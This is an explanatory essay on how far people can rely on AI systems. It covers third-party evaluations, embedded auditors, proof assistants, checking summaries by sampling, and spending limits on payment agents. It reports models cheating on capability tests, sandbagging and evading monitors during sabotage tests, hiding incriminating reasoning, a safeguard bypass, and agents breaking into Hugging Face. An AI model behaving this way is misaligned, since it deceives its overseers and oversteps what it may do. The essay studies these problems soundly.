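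Tests of ability can be inconclusive too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. Sol exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The 95 per cent interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

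METR considers none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

METR found Sol's open misconduct partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more. That worry is reasonable, because the model's record would probably look clean whether training had removed the misconduct or taught the model to conceal it. METR argues that telling these cases apart requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

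Another approach is to monitor the model's chain of thought, but this may not reveal what drives its behaviour. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, cites research from 2023 showing that a model's stated reasoning can omit the features that led to its answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could underperform on purpose undetected and sometimes escaped notice during sabotage tasks.

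OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is otherwise better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. How encouraging this is depends on how much the monitors miss. If they catch 80 per cent of both models' misbehaviour, Astra misbehaves about half as often as Sol. But if they catch 80 per cent of Sol's and only 40 per cent of Astra's, the two misbehave about equally often. These rates are invented, and detection may have fallen much less than that in ordinary use, but the number of flags alone doesn't show how often Astra misbehaves.

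Even a firm verdict on one model might not apply to its successor. When researchers gave the retrained o4-mini further training in skills such as coding, its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent, though still far below the original 8.7 per cent. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by the looped transformer, a new design OpenAI had used in Astra. They mainly feared that other companies would take the design further and eventually build models whose reasoning nobody could follow.

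The version a company releases may also differ from the one outsiders tested. In *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, Transformer (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a general way around the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration.

These models may still be trustworthy. Apollo Research found no evidence that the models it tested in 2025 were proactively pursuing long-term goals that conflicted with their developers' intentions. But a careful reader of all these results could be unsure how a model would behave in the importer's office. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), said it is very difficult to make sure that such results reveal much outside the test settings.

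### What outside assessment adds

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model that describes how they tested it and what they found. The card is testimony from a company that wants people to use the model. It can still be good evidence, especially when the company reports something unwelcome, as OpenAI did about Astra's reasoning. But it covers only what the company thought to look for and chose to publish.

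Outside reviewers sometimes reach a different verdict from the developer's. METR (2026) reviewed part of a February 2026 risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the overall risk.

Until recently, outside evaluators depended heavily on the companies' permission. METR disclosed that OpenAI could legally have prevented it from publishing conclusions about Sol that relied on confidential information. It said that OpenAI's review had not changed the conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

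In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access". At the end of the month, executives of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a document at the White House committing to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR notes that these steps are voluntary.

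Anthropic has since given six METR researchers access close to that of its own staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the researchers have company computers, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

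Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture is less independent. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

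OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table draws on the terms quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect this | It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
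| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | It covers one run, while METR had proposed a broad survey |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It lasts six weeks, and the public will not see results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

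This is less than employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

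Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI, so it has an interest too, but the terms of the assessment support much of its complaint. OpenAI has less control over the verdicts than over what is investigated. Apollo says OpenAI cannot demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable, and that Apollo can report any refusal to confirm what an employee said.

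Evaluators who work inside a company may benefit most from access to records of ordinary use. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models attempted subversion while employees used them for real work. This is like having a bilingual reader check passages that a translator delivered before anyone mentioned checking, and an artificial test cannot replace it. But the records have to be complete. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found new vulnerabilities.

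Assessors also depend on sources they cannot fully check. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and the outside researchers who investigated had six days on site. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, even though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers.

Most of this work concerns whether a model might deceive its developer or escape control. The importer has reason to care about that if she lets a model pay her suppliers. But even a thorough and favourable report would give her almost no evidence about whether the model translates breakage clauses correctly.

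### Reasons for doubt that a certificate leaves standing

In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue that people can have good reason to distrust a system even after independent bodies have certified it. They imagine a health insurer that uses a program to estimate a customer's risk of various illnesses and raises her premium. She might distrust it because the insurer gains from overestimating risks, because she cannot see how it calculates her score, or because she thinks no machine should make such a decision.

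Only some of these are reasons to doubt the score. If auditors compared the program's estimates with the illnesses that customers later developed and found no bias, the insurer's incentive would be a much weaker reason for doubt. The objection to machines making such decisions would remain, because it applies even to a perfectly accurate program. Calibration concerns how far to rely on the score, and the customer can contest its use for other reasons.

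The example does show that how far one should rely on a program can depend on who runs it. Suppose the manufacturer offers to send the importer translations from the same program she already uses. She would have to consider whether he had altered its instructions or edited the output, and no certificate for the program could rule this out.

Paaßen and colleagues also hold that trust and distrust can coexist. It can be appropriate to trust a system with the tasks it was trained for and distrust it with others. They consider distrusting everything impossible in practice and do not recommend it.

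In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Google researchers Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) ask what AI systems would have to be like to deserve trust as sources. They focus on systems that seek or produce knowledge without continuous human input and so change what people know and believe. They leave open whether such systems have justified beliefs, and propose three properties that people could verify: demonstrable competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour.

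Some of these properties are easier to verify than others. Tests can establish competence in tasks like those tested. Virtuous behaviour is harder to establish, because a model might behave well only when it recognises a test. Falsifiability is the most useful of the three to someone in the importer's position. If a source's claims are open to refutation, she or someone else may be able to catch an error without first deciding whether the source is trustworthy. How much this helps depends on what she wants the system to do.

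### A proof that another program has checked

A mathematician can rely on a machine-written proof without trusting the model that wrote it. She needs the proof in a formal language, so that a program called a proof assistant can check whether every step follows from the rules. Duede and Davey recommended this arrangement for opaque systems. The steps would be no less valid if the model recognised the task as a test or gave a misleading account of its methods.

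She relies instead on the proof assistant, and on the formal statement meaning what she thinks it means. Suppose a model appears to have proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, but the formal definition of "prime" mistakenly includes every odd number. The proof is then trivial, because every even number above two is the sum of 1 and another odd number. The proof assistant would correctly accept it, but Goldbach's conjecture would remain unproved.

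A second proof assistant, written by different people, can check the steps independently. Mathematicians have to check the statement and its definitions themselves, but these are usually much shorter than the proof. If they read only the model's explanation of what the formal statement means, they are relying on the model again.

The mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026 also contained unformalised results, which a proof assistant cannot check until someone formalises them. A reader of these results relies on the model's argument, her own ability to follow it, and any experts who have checked it. She can limit the harm from an error by treating such a result as a conjecture. She can still explore its consequences, and if she marks every claim that depends on it, she can withdraw those claims if somebody finds a mistake. An engineer who had used the result to design a bridge could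 not undo the error so easily.

### A summary that the reader can only sample

Suppose the importer receives 600 pages of laboratory reports on the manufacturer's tiles. They are in English, so she could read them, but that would take a week she doesn't have. A program gives her a four-page summary. If she uses the summary to decide whether to buy, she relies on it to be accurate and to leave out nothing important.

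She can check the statements by looking up the pages they came from. Omissions are harder to find, because nothing in the summary points to them. Suppose three of the 600 pages describe serious defects that the summary doesn't mention. If she reads 30 pages at random, the chance that she finds at least one of the three is

1 − (570 ÷ 600) × (569 ÷ 599) × (568 ÷ 598) = 0.143

or about 14 per cent. She can do better by searching the reports for words such as "crack" and "slip", though only for defects she has thought of.

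Unlike tests of a model's character, this check doesn't depend on whether the program can recognise a test, because the summary already exists when she chooses which pages to read. The reports are independent of the program, provided she got them from the laboratory. A second program's summary is a less independent check, because that program may overlook the same sorts of things as the first. Asking the first program whether it missed anything is close to bootstrapping.

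She can also limit what she uses the summary for. It might be good enough for deciding which reports to read first or whether to keep negotiating. But she should read the pages on slip resistance herself before she tells a nursing home that the tiles are slip-resistant.

### An agent with access to accounts

An AI agent can act as well as answer, for example by sending emails or making payments. Suppose the importer has one pay her routine invoices for packaging and local transport. She can check a proof or a summary for mistakes before acting on it, but the agent's mistakes may take effect before anyone sees them. She therefore relies on how the agent behaves when it makes a payment, including how it responds to a forged invoice.

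OpenAI reports that in realistic workplace tests Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions such as making unauthorised transactions or deleting data. This is a reason to prefer Astra to Sol, but she can't infer from it how likely Astra is to make an unauthorised payment in her office. She would need that probability to apply the rule for deciding when to rely and when to check.

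Her bank statement and her suppliers' own records are independent checks on the agent, unlike its report of what it has paid. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour, and that the tools for observing them therefore need strong protection. Requiring the agent to ask her permission each time doesn't help much either. Lumbroso points out that some coding agents ask people to approve commands whose consequences they cannot realistically assess in the time available. Similarly, she hasn't checked an invoice if she approves it without knowing what it is for.

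Limits help her more, because they work even if she has no idea how reliable the agent is. She could give it a separate account holding €5,000, from which the bank will pay only suppliers on her list, and never more than €500 without her approval. If she reads the bank statement before each top-up, she can lose at most €5,000 in bad payments. If the bank also delayed each payment, she would have time to cancel mistakes.

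The bank has to enforce these limits, because if they exist only in the agent's instructions, she relies on the agent to follow them. The limits also don't cover everything she could lose. An agent that can send emails in her name might accept a €500,000 order, so it should write drafts for her to send. If it can alter her records, she needs a copy that it cannot reach.

### Reasons that somebody can test

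Suppose the agent reports that it paid a packaging company early to get a discount. Lumbroso would ask whether this explanation tells the importer why the agent paid early, in a way that she can check, or serves only to secure her approval. He calls the first an epistemic use of language and the second a cybernetic use. The same sentence can serve either use, so she cannot tell which it is from the wording.

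He proposes that an agent should record, with every important choice, the condition under which it would have chosen differently. For example, the agent might record that it paid early to get a 2 per cent discount but would have waited if the discount had been below 1 per cent. The record would also include the options, the recommendation, the reasons for it and the agent's confidence.

An agent could invent such a condition, so Lumbroso adds a test with two parts:

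1. Someone who took no part in the work reads only the record. She predicts what the agent would do if something relevant changed, such as a discount of 0.5 per cent, and if something irrelevant changed, such as the colour of the company's logo.
2. The same version of the model then receives the original instructions afresh, once unchanged and once with each change, but without the record. The importer compares its choices with the predictions.

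If the model still pays early for a 0.5 per cent discount, the recorded condition may not have affected its decision. If changing the logo's colour changes its decision, the model may be responding to something the record left out. Either result could also come from missing context or random variation, so it justifies investigation but not yet a conclusion.

This is a better check than reading the agent's explanation, because the agent's behaviour can contradict the record. But a record can pass without containing good reasons. An agent that always chose one overpriced supplier could state that policy accurately and pass every time. A model might also recognise that the fresh run is a test, although this should be harder with instructions from a real job than with an artificial scenario. Lumbroso supports his proposal mainly with episodes from his own work, which he presents as illustrations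 rather than controlled evidence.

The importer cannot always check a reason herself. He distinguishes between legible, contestable and verifiable reasons. If the agent writes that it withheld a payment because of a clause in a foreign contract, she can read the reason and ask what would overturn it, but she needs someone who knows the language to verify it.

### Does checking defeat the purpose?

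People delegate work to save time. If the importer has to inspect every payment, she might as well make the payments herself. Keeping and reading records also takes time, and Nguyen's example of the online calendar suggests that some tools are useful only because people can stop thinking about them.

The best reply is that she need not check everything. Lumbroso proposes that the agent keep records continuously and that people test only a sample of them from time to time. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 payments a year and each takes three minutes to check. Checking them all would take 50 hours, while checking 50 chosen at random would take two and a half. If 50 of the 1,000 were wrong, the sample would have about a 93 per cent chance of including at least one.

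Sampling is much worse at finding rare errors. If only five payments were wrong, the sample would include any of them only about 23 per cent of the time. The limits on the account keep such rare errors affordable, because five errors of at most €500 cannot cost her more than €2,500. As with her translation program, she should decide in advance how much to check, and draw a new sample whenever the company changes the model.

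This reply works for frequent, small tasks. It doesn't help with a single decision that could ruin her, because she has no repeated cases to sample and might not recover from an error. She needs an independent check on that decision, even if the check takes longer than the program saved her. For some jobs, limiting an agent enough to make its errors tolerable would also leave it with little to do, and she would be better off doing those jobs herself.
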